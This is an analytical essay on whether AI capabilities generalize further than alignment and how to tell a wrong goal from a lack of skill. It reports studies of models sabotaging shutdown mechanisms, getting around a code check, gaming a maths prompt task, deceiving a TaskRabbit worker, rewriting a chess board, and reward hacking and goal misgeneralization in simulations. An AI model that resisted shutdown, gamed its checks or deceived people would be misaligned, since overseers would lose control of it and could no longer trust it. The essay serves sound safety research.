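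On this account, human abilities leapt ahead because culture removed an enormous source of waste. AI training has no similar waste to remove. Developers put most of their computing power into training one large model directly, rather than running billions of steps of learning inside a model, deleting the result and then making one small adjustment to the next model's design. To reproduce the human case, they would have to build a learning process whose training signal didn't take human values into account, let it do perhaps a billion times more learning than the process that shaped it, and leave it unsupervised.

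The same critics deny that contraception is an example of poor generalization. Ancestral and modern humans grew up in different environments, so they are more like two models with the same design and different training data than one model that behaves well in training and badly afterwards. This is a fair warning against taking the analogy too literally, but it doesn't refute the example. Adults who had grown up without the contraceptive pill took it when it became available, and their desires had not changed.

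The objection about culture is a strong argument against the idea that AI must make a similar leap for similar reasons, but it doesn't rule out a leap by another route. AI systems can contribute to AI research or gather new training data. A system that keeps notes for itself could also accumulate knowledge outside its training, much as people accumulate it outside their genes.

Critics expect alignment methods to survive most such advances. If developers learn to train models on human feedback and then find a more efficient way to scale the models up, the feedback methods should still work after some ordinary engineering. Developers can test this now by combining an alignment method with an advance in capability and measuring whether the method becomes less effective. The critics make an exception for methods that depend on the details of a model's internal structure, and they see more risk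 in letting AI systems refine their own training data, because data shapes a model's values far more than its architecture does. If alignment methods hold up in these tests, that would be evidence against the speed and breakage claims for advances of that size. Defenders of Soares's view reply that they are concerned about much larger advances.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI training differs from evolution, but they do not find the difference reassuring. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also from the book's supplement, notes that everything natural selection learned had to fit into a genome of about 750 megabytes, which favoured simple solutions. To make people look like good friends, genes that made them real friends may have been simpler than genes for a complete guide to deception. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter of an AI model directly, so the model has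 room for an enormous number of separate patterns of conversation. It could therefore learn to sound friendly without becoming friendly.

This answer weakens their own argument. If the two processes differ so much that human friendliness is a poor guide to AI, then the timing of humanity's break with reproduction is a poor guide as well. The analogy is more convincing as evidence that intense selection for one result can produce a mind that wants something else. The economist Robin Hanson, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), similarly paraphrases the book as saying that we can learn little from a mind's training about what it will want outside that training. That is a reason to be uncertain about an AI's goals, but predicting that they will be harmful requires a further argument.

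### Gradual progress and the first real opportunity

Much of the book's case depends on a division between the time before an AI is capable of killing people and the time after. The supplement, in a passage quoted in the debate over the book, says that people must align the AI before that point and that the alignment must then carry over to the conditions after it.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak objects to this division in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). He expects AI systems to pass human level in different skills at different times. People working with AI would also become more capable, including at defence and at research on controlling AI, and they could apply lessons from each generation of systems to the next. Barak calls the opposing view "anti empirical" because its supporters can dismiss any success as having come before the change that matters.

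One reply in the discussion of Barak's essay is that gradual progress can still lead to a new situation. An AI with a 10% chance of taking over might try, perhaps because it expected stronger rivals later, and the attempt would be a warning. An AI with a 95% chance would still face a choice that no earlier system had faced. Barak's objection is strongest where small wrong goals show up early and developers correct their causes, and it is weaker against a treacherous turn.

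### Why alignment might generalize further

Millidge was prompted by a paper on training language models with human feedback, which conjectures that the reward model usually generalizes better than the model that writes the answers. Millidge takes this as a clue that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, and gives five reasons to believe it.

A reward model is often a small network, or even a single layer, on top of a large language model that has already learned to represent text. Developers put relatively little effort into reward models, and they work. Millidge also finds language models' judgements about whether situations are ethical not obviously worse than human judgements. This is reasonable evidence that a capable model has learned concepts that make human preferences easy to predict. It's weaker evidence that the predictions stay accurate under optimization, since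 Gao and colleagues found that optimizing against a reward model eventually made answers worse.

Uncertainty also affects alignment and capabilities differently. A system that doesn't know whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and avoid it, whereas one that doesn't know how to achieve something must explore in the right way to find out. Avoiding uncertain outcomes would help an agent that recognized its own uncertainty, but an agent that was confidently wrong about what people wanted would go ahead anyway.

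Millidge also draws an analogy to mathematics, where checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Similarly, it is easier to say whether an imagined future would be good than to bring it about. The analogy works less well for a plan whose effects are unclear than for an accurately described outcome. Yudkowsky argues that people could not inspect the output of a much smarter system and determine whether its consequences would be good. If so, judging a plan would require some of the same knowledge as acting.

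The other two reasons are observations about people. Adults are much better at criticizing outcomes than at producing them, and Millidge thinks that few human problems come from mistaking bad situations for good ones. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can get it. This supports the idea that preferences can extend beyond abilities, but it is little evidence about whether anyone else shares those preferences. A child who clearly wants sweets it can't reach may have parents who don't want it to have them.

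These reasons rest on the claim that models pick up an understanding of human values almost automatically, because people constantly write about their values and models are trained on that text. That understanding can also extend well beyond current abilities. For example, almost everyone has a view on whether someone should make a devastating new plague, though hardly anyone knows how to make one. Acting effectively over long periods in an unpredictable world is much harder to learn, and Millidge pointed to the struggles of AI agents in 2024 as evidence. Agents have since become much more capable, so this part of the comparison now supports Millidge's argument less.

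Millidge mainly argues that an agent's understanding of what people want extends to more situations than its ability to act. But an agent can understand a value without being guided by it. The book's supplement gives the example of a model that can predict what drunk people will say without becoming drunk. Soares had likewise written in advance that correct answers to moral questions would be little evidence of alignment.

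Still, if a model already understands what people want, developers only have to direct it towards what it has learned, which should take far less data than the original training. Training GPT-3, an early large language model, cost millions of dollars, while training it further to summarize text cost thousands. Millidge's argument therefore suggests that alignment may take less data and money, even if it isn't automatic. It also suggests that greater capability could help alignment, since a better model has a more accurate concept of what people want.

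The remaining difficulty is making sure that training directs the model towards the right concept. A capable model also understands what raters approve of, and in most training examples that concept and the right one lead to the same answer. Millidge leaves open which values to choose and is unsure how to instil them in an agent. Millidge also warns that an agent could find flaws in a reward model if developers let it optimize directly against that model without limits, especially when the agent is much more powerful than the reward model.

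### Autonomy and what the agent has learned

The two arguments assume different things about how future AI will work. Millidge's reasons fit an AI whose work people keep reviewing, while Soares has in mind an AI that makes discoveries on its own and acts on them.

An AI learns autonomously, in the relevant sense, if it can generate ideas, pick out the good ones and build on them without outside help. Humans can do this. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with only pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics. Each discovery also creates new options, so an autonomous learner keeps putting itself in situations unlike its training, even if the world around it stays the same.

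An agent's skills can carry over to new situations because it can check ideas for consistency and see whether plans work, but its good behaviour depends on what it learned to care about. It may have learned to want what its operators intend, or it may have learned to want something that only coincided with obedience in training. Similarly, many people enjoy looking out over a landscape from a height, probably because the habit helped their ancestors to find food and spot danger. A video game can now satisfy the same desire without giving the player any information about their surroundings, so the desire no longer has its old effect.

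These two differences, in how independently the AI learns and in what it has learned to want, give four cases.

| | People review each new step | The AI makes and uses discoveries alone |
|---|---|---|
| **It learned obedience itself** | Good behaviour carries over, and people can clarify what they want | Good behaviour carries over if the motive survives the AI's own rethinking |
| **It learned something that coincided with obedience** | People can correct the difference if they notice it | The difference can grow without correction |

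Optimists about alignment mostly expect the cases in the left-hand column or the top row. People who use AI today often see its work as it progresses and can give their opinion of new options as they come up, so its good behaviour doesn't have to generalize far before someone checks it. This protection weakens as people hand over longer tasks and review only the results. It also depends on people being able to recognize problems.

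If an AI works alone, its safety depends more on its motives. An AI that finds new ways to think about protein folding might also find new ways to think about its own goals. But an AI that wants to solve a technical problem may apply all its ingenuity to the problem and none to its motives. Pessimists reply that it must reflect on its own thinking to make real discoveries, and that this could lead it to reinterpret what it wants. Neither side has much evidence about AI systems that learn in this open-ended way.

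Developers have advantages that evolution lacked. They can test a model in artificial situations, look for signs of its goals in its internal workings and supervise it in use. Tests before release can cover only what the testers imagine, which matters most for an AI that will invent its own options. Supervision can respond to those options as they arise. Either testing or supervision could help developers tell obedience from something that resembles it. This is close to what Hubinger calls inner alignment, which means ensuring that models behave well for the right reasons, so that they also behave well in situations nobody can check.

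In the data-entry task, an agent trying to do what its user intends and an agent trying to get its answers past the check will submit the same work unless a file is empty, in which case the second agent will invent a summary. Greater skill gives the first agent no reason to invent summaries, but it makes the second agent's inventions harder to spot.

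## How to tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill

An agent may leave work half-finished because it is honest but lacks skill, or because it is cheating clumsily. These two explanations predict different behavior as the agent becomes more skilled. However, the training that improved the agent's skill may also have removed a wrong goal it once had.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose an early agent in the data-entry task crashes at the command line and never reaches the empty file. If its goal was to get past the check, a more skilled version will submit an invented summary. If it only lacked skill, a more skilled version will finish the other tasks and report that the file is empty. If training is removing a wrong goal, the next few versions will sometimes invent a summary and later ones rarely will.

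| As the agent improves | Hidden wrong goal | Lack of skill | Wrong goal that training removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attempts at the wrong goal** | Stay level, or drop out of sight if the agent conceals them | None, though accidents happen and become rarer | Fall |
| **Share of attempts that succeed** | Rises | Does not apply | Rises for any attempts that remain |
| **Direction of error** | Towards the same outcome | Scattered, unless the agent has misunderstood something | Towards the same outcome, for as long as the errors last |
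| **Repetition when the task is rerun** | Frequent | Usually low | Lower with each version |

Misunderstandings complicate the middle column. A bookkeeping agent that believes the tax rate is 15% when it is 20% will make the same error, in the same direction, on every run. Conflicting instructions have a similar effect. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, points out that a model might delete important material because its instructions conflict, and that conflict would remain on the next run. Repetition is therefore good evidence against a random slip, but not against a misunderstanding.

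A hidden goal differs from one that training removes mainly in the number of attempts, so an agent that has merely learned to cheat where nobody is looking will seem to fit in the right-hand column.

### Weighing a success and a clean record

Bayes' rule compares how likely an observation is if an agent has a hidden wrong goal with how likely it is if the agent doesn't. The numbers below are invented.

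Suppose that 10% of agents of some kind have a hidden wrong goal. Suppose also that 60% of the agents with such a goal succeed at the same harmful action again and again, as do 10% of the agents without one. Out of 1,000 agents, 100 have a hidden wrong goal, and 60 of them show this pattern. Of the other 900, 90 also show it. If developers see the pattern in one of these agents, the probability that it has a hidden wrong goal is therefore 60 out of 150, or 40%.

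The developers might instead see no failures, which is 80% likely if the agent has a concealed goal and 95% likely otherwise. Out of 1,000 agents, 80 with a concealed goal and 855 without one would show no failures. Seeing no failures therefore lowers the probability of a concealed goal only from 10% to 80 out of 935, or about 8.6%.

It would take eleven independent clean records of this kind to bring the 40% back below 10%. The records probably wouldn't be independent, because an agent that hid its goal in one test would tend to hide it in the next.

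The 40% also depends heavily on how often agents without a hidden goal would do the same thing. If confusing instructions led 30% of them to do it, instead of 10%, the repeated success would raise the probability to only 18%. Investigating an agent therefore consists largely of ruling out other causes.

### Supplying skill and changing the incentive

The most direct test is to supply the missing skill and see whether harm follows. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) points out that one model might try to avoid being shut down without knowing the right commands, while another might be able to block a shutdown when told to but not try otherwise. Testers should therefore help only with the ordinary task. For example, they can help the data-entry agent with the command line so that it can reach the empty file, and what it does there is evidence about its goal. Explaining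 how to fool the check may suggest that goal to the agent as well as teach it the skill.

Sometimes the missing skill is judgement. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* (2026), an essay on investigating why models take bad actions, describes a test in which researchers gave Kimi K2 Thinking a set of maths problems and asked it to write a prompt that would make an older model, GPT-3.5, better at maths in general. Kimi often tailored the prompt to those particular problems, which raised the score without improving GPT-3.5's maths in general. When the researchers made Kimi write down after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this, it stopped. They concluded that the behaviour came from poor judgement, not deliberate cheating.

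That is plausible, but the extra step also signalled that somebody objected to the shortcut, which would give a model that wanted a grader's approval a reason to stop. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson found that changing the prompt or the environment was by far their best way to check an explanation, but they warned that it can be hard to know what a change has affected.

Another test is to change the incentive. In a second experiment with Kimi, the researchers asked it to add an automatic check to some code and then save one small file. The code already contained many errors that the check looked for, so the check blocked the save. Kimi could either fix all the errors or break its instructions by getting around the check. It got around the check in 13% of runs, and its written reasoning included remarks about how much work the fixes would be.

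Kimi cheated less when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding effort. When asked about the situation as an outsider, it never said that the errors should stay, as it sometimes should have if it had misunderstood what the user wanted. The researchers then let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, to find out whether it would hide the shortcut, and it showed no sign of doing so. They concluded that the laziness was real, but found no substantial evidence that Kimi believed it was defying the user. They added that Kimi might have suspected a test or misunderstood the choice of review.

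Avoiding work the user asked for is a wrong goal, though a modest one. The evidence for it here is good because two different predictions came true. Researchers can also change the incentive by training a model to hold different beliefs about what its grader rewards.

A model's own explanation is a less reliable guide. Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. Files available to the model showed that the company's main client was using the product to monitor an ethnic minority. The model raised the alarm in 65% of runs, usually giving several reasons. Removing the ethically troubling details cut the rate to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change. Yet ethics was not the reason the model gave most often. The model also raised the alarm in 88% of emails to the company's board but only 23% of emails to a regulator, which is odd if its main purpose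 was to stop the surveillance.

*Model Incrimination*, which investigates six environments, reports that frontier models exploit flaws in their tasks strategically, while weaker models exploit them without a strategy. This only partly fits the masking argument, because if the weaker models had no strategic aim, their incompetence was not hiding one. The frontier models would have developed the aim along with the skill.

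### Confused instructions and shutdown resistance

The best-known dispute over whether a model has a wrong goal or is confused concerns shutdown. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine. Some models, especially OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the problems, sometimes even after being told to allow the shutdown.

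This could mean that the models wanted to survive, or that they had been told both to solve the problems and to accept shutdown and didn't know which instruction took priority. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested the second explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) by running Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of five conditions.

| What the researchers told the model | Runs in which it complied |
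|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| It must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing a shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the problems | 100% |

The researchers counted any response other than immediately asking for the next problem as a failure to comply, even an attempt to save the answers. So the first row does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in 93% of runs. With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied fully, over 500 runs each.

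Google DeepMind's team concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive. The threat of replacement is the most informative condition, since it should have made a model that valued its own survival more likely to resist shutdown. But the threat may not have seemed real. In a third of the runs where Gemini had no advance instruction and failed to comply, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

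Palisade's later experiments make confusion less convincing as a complete explanation. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% when Palisade told it that allowing shutdown took priority over any other instruction, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. Google DeepMind's team found that Palisade's wording worked less well than their own, and took this as further evidence that models are very sensitive to phrasing.

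The two groups disagree less than the headlines suggest. Palisade's researchers also attribute the resistance largely to a drive to complete tasks, and say they never claimed it came from a wish to survive. Critics of the Google DeepMind study reply that this drive is worrying enough. An agent that avoids shutdown because shutdown would stop it from finishing is reasoning as instrumental convergence predicts. A clear instruction may override that reasoning in one situation without removing it, and developers can't write an instruction for every situation in advance.

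These experiments are good evidence against a strong survival drive in the models that complied. They are weaker evidence against a wrong goal, because finishing the work after the user has said to stop is a wrong goal if the agent understands the request. A model that understood its instructions better might comply more often, but one that still put finishing the work first and became better at disabling scripts would be harder to stop.

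### Anecdotes and control conditions

Summerfield and colleagues think researchers have been too quick to see goals in results like these. They compare research on scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. In one famous story, a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan for the first time and signed "water bird". Researchers collected such stories without asking how often an ape would produce a sensible combination by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded and counted every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

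In a widely repeated story, GPT-4 hires a worker through TaskRabbit and pretends to be blind so that the worker will solve a CAPTCHA for it. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing.

In another of their examples, a study of models playing chess against a strong program confused goals with lack of skill. It counted unexpected moves as possible hacks, because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent. But a model that is bad at chess also makes unexpected moves. The same study had much better evidence about o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games.

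A control condition can help tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill. If a researcher tells a model to recommend one dessert and then tells it that another is better, the model may waver between them, which is harmless. Some shutdown experiments also give the model conflicting instructions. If models waver just as much over dessert as over shutdown, the conflict is enough to explain the behaviour, and the threat to the model adds nothing to the explanation. The control helps identify the cause of the behaviour but reveals little about the danger, because an agent that wavers over shutdown may disable the shutdown mechanism.

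*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) used controls on a much larger scale, with more than 600,000 responses from 23 models in 11 simulated situations. In one situation, an AI assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages could suppress one that recommended discontinuing the assistant. The researchers independently varied twelve features of these situations. Six would matter to a strategic agent, such as whether it was under threat and whether its action would work. The other six included the date and the amount of irrelevant text.

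The researchers found no clear trend of strategic features mattering more for capable models than for weaker ones, as they should have if capable models were increasingly pursuing hidden goals. The two sets of features explained about the same amount of behaviour overall, and whether the unsanctioned action would achieve anything made little difference. This is some evidence that the models were not choosing actions for their results, although the researchers noted that their hints about results were often subtle and that models sometimes recognized a test.

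However, more capable models reacted more strongly when their goals conflicted with those of the people they worked for. But when the researchers read the transcripts behind one of the largest effects, they found that recent Claude models had failed to send an urgent email because they had stopped to ask the user for clarification. From the statistic alone, this would have looked like growing defiance.

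Bad behaviour was so rare at first that Järviniemi and colleagues had to adjust the situations until it appeared, which can bias the results. Suppose researchers keep altering a scenario that contains a threat until the model misbehaves, partly by luck. If they then remove the threat, misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat didn't cause it. The team tried to avoid this bias by making their adjustments on random combinations of features and models.

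Scepticism can also go too far. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a benign explanation. One of them is Claude Mythos Preview's excessive drive to finish users' tasks, which is still a modest wrong goal even though it isn't a secret plan.

### Rerunning the task

A simpler test is to run the same task many times. An agent with a stable wrong goal should keep missing in the same direction, while a confused one should miss in different directions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this idea into a statistic:

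**error = bias² + variance**

**error incoherence = variance ÷ error**

Error is the average squared distance between the outputs and the target. Bias is the distance between the average output and the target, and variance is the average squared distance between the outputs and their own average. Error incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, which measures how inconsistent the outputs are. The examples below all have a target of 0.

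| Outputs | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 0, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| −2, 2, −2, 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The first and last agents are equally wrong, but only the first is wrong in a consistent way. The measure used for a set of questions is the summed variance divided by the total error.

Multiple-choice answers are not numbers, so the researchers used the KL divergence to measure distance between sets of probabilities:

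**expected error = KL(y ‖ f̄) + average of KL(f̄ ‖ f)**

Here y gives the correct answer a probability of 1, and f is the set of probabilities from a single run. The average f̄ is the geometric mean of those probabilities over all runs, rescaled so that they add up to 1. The first term corresponds to bias² and the second to variance.

For coding tasks, incoherence was calculated from which automatic tests each program passed. If a model passes a test in a fraction p of its runs, its error is 1 − p, its bias² is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Incoherence is variance divided by error, which equals p. If a model improves from passing 10% of the time to 90%, its incoherence therefore rises from 0.1 to 0.9 whatever its goals are, so the measure cannot separate goals from skill on a single pass-or-fail test.

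### Results by reasoning length and model size

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models, which were current in summer 2025. The tasks included difficult science questions (the GPQA benchmark), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), real software problems (SWE-bench) and questions about topics such as self-preservation. They generally collected at least 30 responses to each question.

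Across all the tasks and frontier models in the study, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter responses to the same question, split at the median length. Errors in the longer responses were much more incoherent, although both groups were about equally accurate. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers also reduced incoherence, but an agent can't average an action it has already taken, such as deleting a file, with another attempt.

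Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest ones, incoherence stayed level or rose as model size increased, though the trend was noisy. In a small survey from the same paper, one group of people ranked humans, animals, AI models and organizations by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent to the first group seemed less coherent to the second.

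The remaining experiment bears most directly on whether models learn skills or goals first. The researchers trained small models, of 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers interpreted this as the models learning the right objective before learning to pursue it reliably, the reverse of what Soares would expect. However, every training example pointed towards the correct objective, so the models had little opportunity to learn a wrong one.

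Hägele and colleagues believe that none of their tasks had a seriously flawed training objective. They worry that if an objective is flawed, consistent errors would come to dominate as models improve. The data-entry check is a flawed objective because it rewards complete answers whether or not they are true.

### Objections and replies

RobertM argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) that error incoherence doesn't measure whether a system coherently pursues a goal. A very capable system with a variance of 0.001 and a much smaller bias would have an incoherence score of almost 1, yet it might still carry out long plans with hardly a mistake. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything would score 0. Bias can also come from inability. The smallest models in the bowl experiment were consistently wrong because they couldn't follow the path, so their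 bias isn't evidence that they had a different goal.

Others have added that randomness can be skilful. In games such as poker, the best strategy is to vary one's play so that opponents can't predict it. An expert's variation would count as error if it were measured against a single correct move.

A co-author accepted part of this criticism, writing that "coherence" had caused confusion and that a more precise term would be something like "cross-sample error-consistency". The team now uses the term "error incoherence" and acknowledges in its revised summary that the method needs well-defined targets, which limits what it can show about hidden objectives.

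Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, defended the broader conclusion. If a powerful model's errors were nearly all variance, any wrong goal it pursued would differ between runs and over time, which Sohl-Dickstein considers a much better position. Developers try to reduce the total number of errors but do little to change the mix of bias and variance, so there is no reason to assume that the remaining errors will become consistent. The exception is goals that developers instil by mistake, because training would make those consistent. Sohl-Dickstein also argues that trends measured in simple systems have often extended to much larger ones, and expects them to be a better guide to superintelligent systems than thought experiments.

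The finding about length faces a different objection. For many questions, a long argument may be able to make several answers plausible, while a short one can do so for only one or two. Long responses would then vary more because of the questions, even if length had no effect on the models' consistency. Comparing responses to the same question doesn't rule this out, because a long argument could still reach more answers to that question than a short one. The correlation still holds, but it doesn't prove that longer reasoning makes a model less consistent. Sohl-Dickstein considers the link between length and incoherence extremely robust and concedes that the link between intelligence and incoherence is complicated.

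The results also depend on which outcome testers measure. Suppose an agent invents a different summary of the missing article every time it does the data-entry task. Its errors will look random if testers compare the wording, but consistent if they record only whether it reported that the article was missing. Repeating the task can reveal a stable goal, but testers first need some idea of what that goal might be.

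Despite these problems, the study suggests a way to test the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment. A system with strong skills and a wrong objective should usually fail in a consistent way, because its skills would let it find the best route to that objective. If capable models' failures in new situations were mostly random, that would count against the claim. RobertM replies that a deceptive agent could look friendly but inconsistent for as long as anyone was measuring it. Sohl-Dickstein says that such an agent would show up as bias, because it would reliably bring about an outcome nobody wanted. The tests would detect that bias only if they included a situation in which the agent would act on its goal.

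### Whether anything could refute the generalization claim

Barak complains that any success can be dismissed as having come too early. The same complaint applies to Soares's claim, so it is unclear what could count against that claim. Soares anticipated this charge of unfalsifiability in 2022 and listed some evidence in advance.

Soares discounted correct answers to moral questions. He also discounted rising scores on measures of alignment before the sharp left turn, and expected them to create a false sense of security. A technical understanding of how intelligence works could undermine the claim, and so could AI systems that passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, although Soares described these only as "hopefully-I'll-know-it-when-I-see-it" thresholds. A full superintelligence that arrived without the turn would settle the matter, but too late to be useful. Soares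 admitted that most of the evidence that could give an early warning had already appeared, so sceptics would probably remain sceptical until it was too late. He called this property of the theory inconvenient.

The claim is therefore falsifiable in principle, and naming the evidence in advance was fairer than explaining it away afterwards. But the list is hard to use in practice, because Soares's thresholds rely on the same kind of "know-it-when-you-see-it" standard that Summerfield and colleagues criticize the ape researchers for using. The thresholds would be more useful if they specified particular abilities, such as making an original discovery in biology without training for it, and were paired with a prediction of what would happen to an agent's good behaviour at that point.

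Probability theory also limits how far anyone can discount good behaviour. Suppose someone thinks Soares's claim is 50% likely, and that early misbehaviour is 30% likely if the claim is true and 20% likely if it is false. Seeing misbehaviour would raise the 50% to 60%, and seeing none would lower it to about 47%. The drop is small, but it can't be zero for anyone who would have counted misbehaviour as evidence for the claim.

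## Training experiments on how skills and goals transfer

Researchers can test parts of this dispute by training their own agents. They then know what the training rewarded, and can change the situation, the reward or the agent's skill and observe the effect. Early experiments used video games and small simulations. Recent ones use language models, including unreleased versions of commercial systems.

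### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned points. Throughout training, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. The agent practised on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so it had to learn to play rather than memorize routes.

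The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had kept its skills and was using them to move right, which had always led to the coin in training. This kind of failure is called *goal misgeneralization*. The agent stays skilful in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

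Scores alone can make the failure look like partial success, because an agent that runs right will hit many coins by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the standard agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also checked what their agent was running towards. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent carried on through it all 114 times it got there. The training method also produces a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward a situation will lead to. The critic gave its highest estimates at the wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. The two parts of the system had learned different substitutes for the same goal, so talking about "the agent's goal" is a simplification even in a game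 this small.

They proposed a formal way to tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill. It compares how likely the agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing a goal with how likely it would be if the agent were following a simple rule about its immediate surroundings. A failure counts as goal misgeneralization if the agent scores badly and pursuit of a goal is the more likely explanation. In a test on simulated paths across a small grid, a path that led efficiently to the target's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with about 7% for a path that mostly wandered at random from an unfamiliar starting point. The calculation requires a list of possible goals and a probability for each, which the researchers concede are hard to supply outside simple settings.

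Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent pursue it much more reliably, and more variety helped further. Another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough to teach an agent to find them anywhere. But a similar maze experiment needed more variety. An agent that had learned to find cheese in the top right-hand corner kept using that location as a guide until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large area.

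Designers also can't vary features they haven't thought of. In another maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers instead offered the agent a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Training had not established whether colour or shape mattered, and designers might not notice that ambiguity until they saw which object an agent chose.

The CoinRun experiment shows that skills can carry over to new situations when the intended goal does not, which Soares's argument requires. It is weak evidence about how often this happens, because the agent trained only on levels where the coin lay at the far end, so nothing in its training distinguished reaching the coin from reaching the end. The experiment also doesn't test the masking argument, because it didn't compare the harm done by weaker and stronger agents. It does illustrate how masking could work,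 because a clumsier agent would have died in the lava before anyone could see that it was going to run past the coin.

### More capable agents with flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied skill directly. They wrote nine flawed rewards, or proxies, for four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, the Atari game Riverraid and insulin treatment for diabetes. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy, then scored them on a true reward, which represented what people wanted. The largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulation.

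| Simulation | Flaw in the reward | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Did not fall |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Fell abruptly |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces journey time | Fell abruptly |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the junction | Fell abruptly |
| COVID-19 | Penalty for harm to health too small | Did not fall |
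| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Fell abruptly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Did not fall |
| Riverraid | Extra penalty for shooting | Did not fall |
| Diabetes | Health risk replaces cost | Fell, but not abruptly |

True reward fell in five of the nine cases, typically while proxy reward rose. In four of them it fell abruptly, because networks above a certain size had found a different strategy.

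In one traffic simulation, the agent controls a car joining a motorway, and its reward is the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slows the other cars a little. Larger networks learned to stop on the slip road and never merge. As an invented example, suppose there are 20 cars on a one-kilometre stretch, including the agent's, and all of them travel at 20 metres per second if the agent merges. If it stops, the other 19 can travel at 25, which raises the average speed to 23.75, including the stopped car. But if the stopped car is stuck for ten minutes, the average journey takes 68 seconds instead of 50.

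Some of the other declines in true reward depend on whose preferences define it. In the diabetes simulation, the larger networks reduced patients' health risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more overall, even after allowing for fewer emergency visits. The researchers defined the true reward from the viewpoint of a patient with little money. A richer patient might have preferred the larger networks' treatment, in which case the extra skill did no harm.

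In Riverraid, greater skill raised the agent's true reward, the game score, even though its proxy rewarded it for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints, which earned points. Whether competence lowers the true reward therefore depends on where the proxy and the true goal diverge, and on whether a better agent is likely to reach that point.

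Pan and colleagues tried other ways of making agents more capable. With a misweighted reward in Riverraid, longer training raised both the proxy and true rewards at first, then lowered the true reward. Finer control over a car's acceleration lowered the true reward in the traffic simulation, and more testing for the virus tended to lower it slightly in the COVID-19 simulation. These last two declines fit the masking argument less well, because the agents did not clearly get better at earning the proxy reward.

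The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most of the cases, including some where the true reward later fell, so the correlation gave little protection. A developer who had checked the proxy on weak agents would have had good reason to trust it.

This is the most direct controlled test of the masking argument, because the flawed reward stays the same while skill increases. It is good evidence that greater skill can turn a tolerable objective into a harmful one. But it leaves out much of the argument:

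- **Correction.** Every agent trained on the flawed reward, and nothing in training discouraged the behaviour it encouraged. The experiment therefore can't show whether skill grows faster than developers can remove wrong goals.
- **Visible failure.** The smaller networks that merged onto the motorway looked successful. They resemble the recommendation system that starts by improving its users' experience more than the clumsy data-entry agent.
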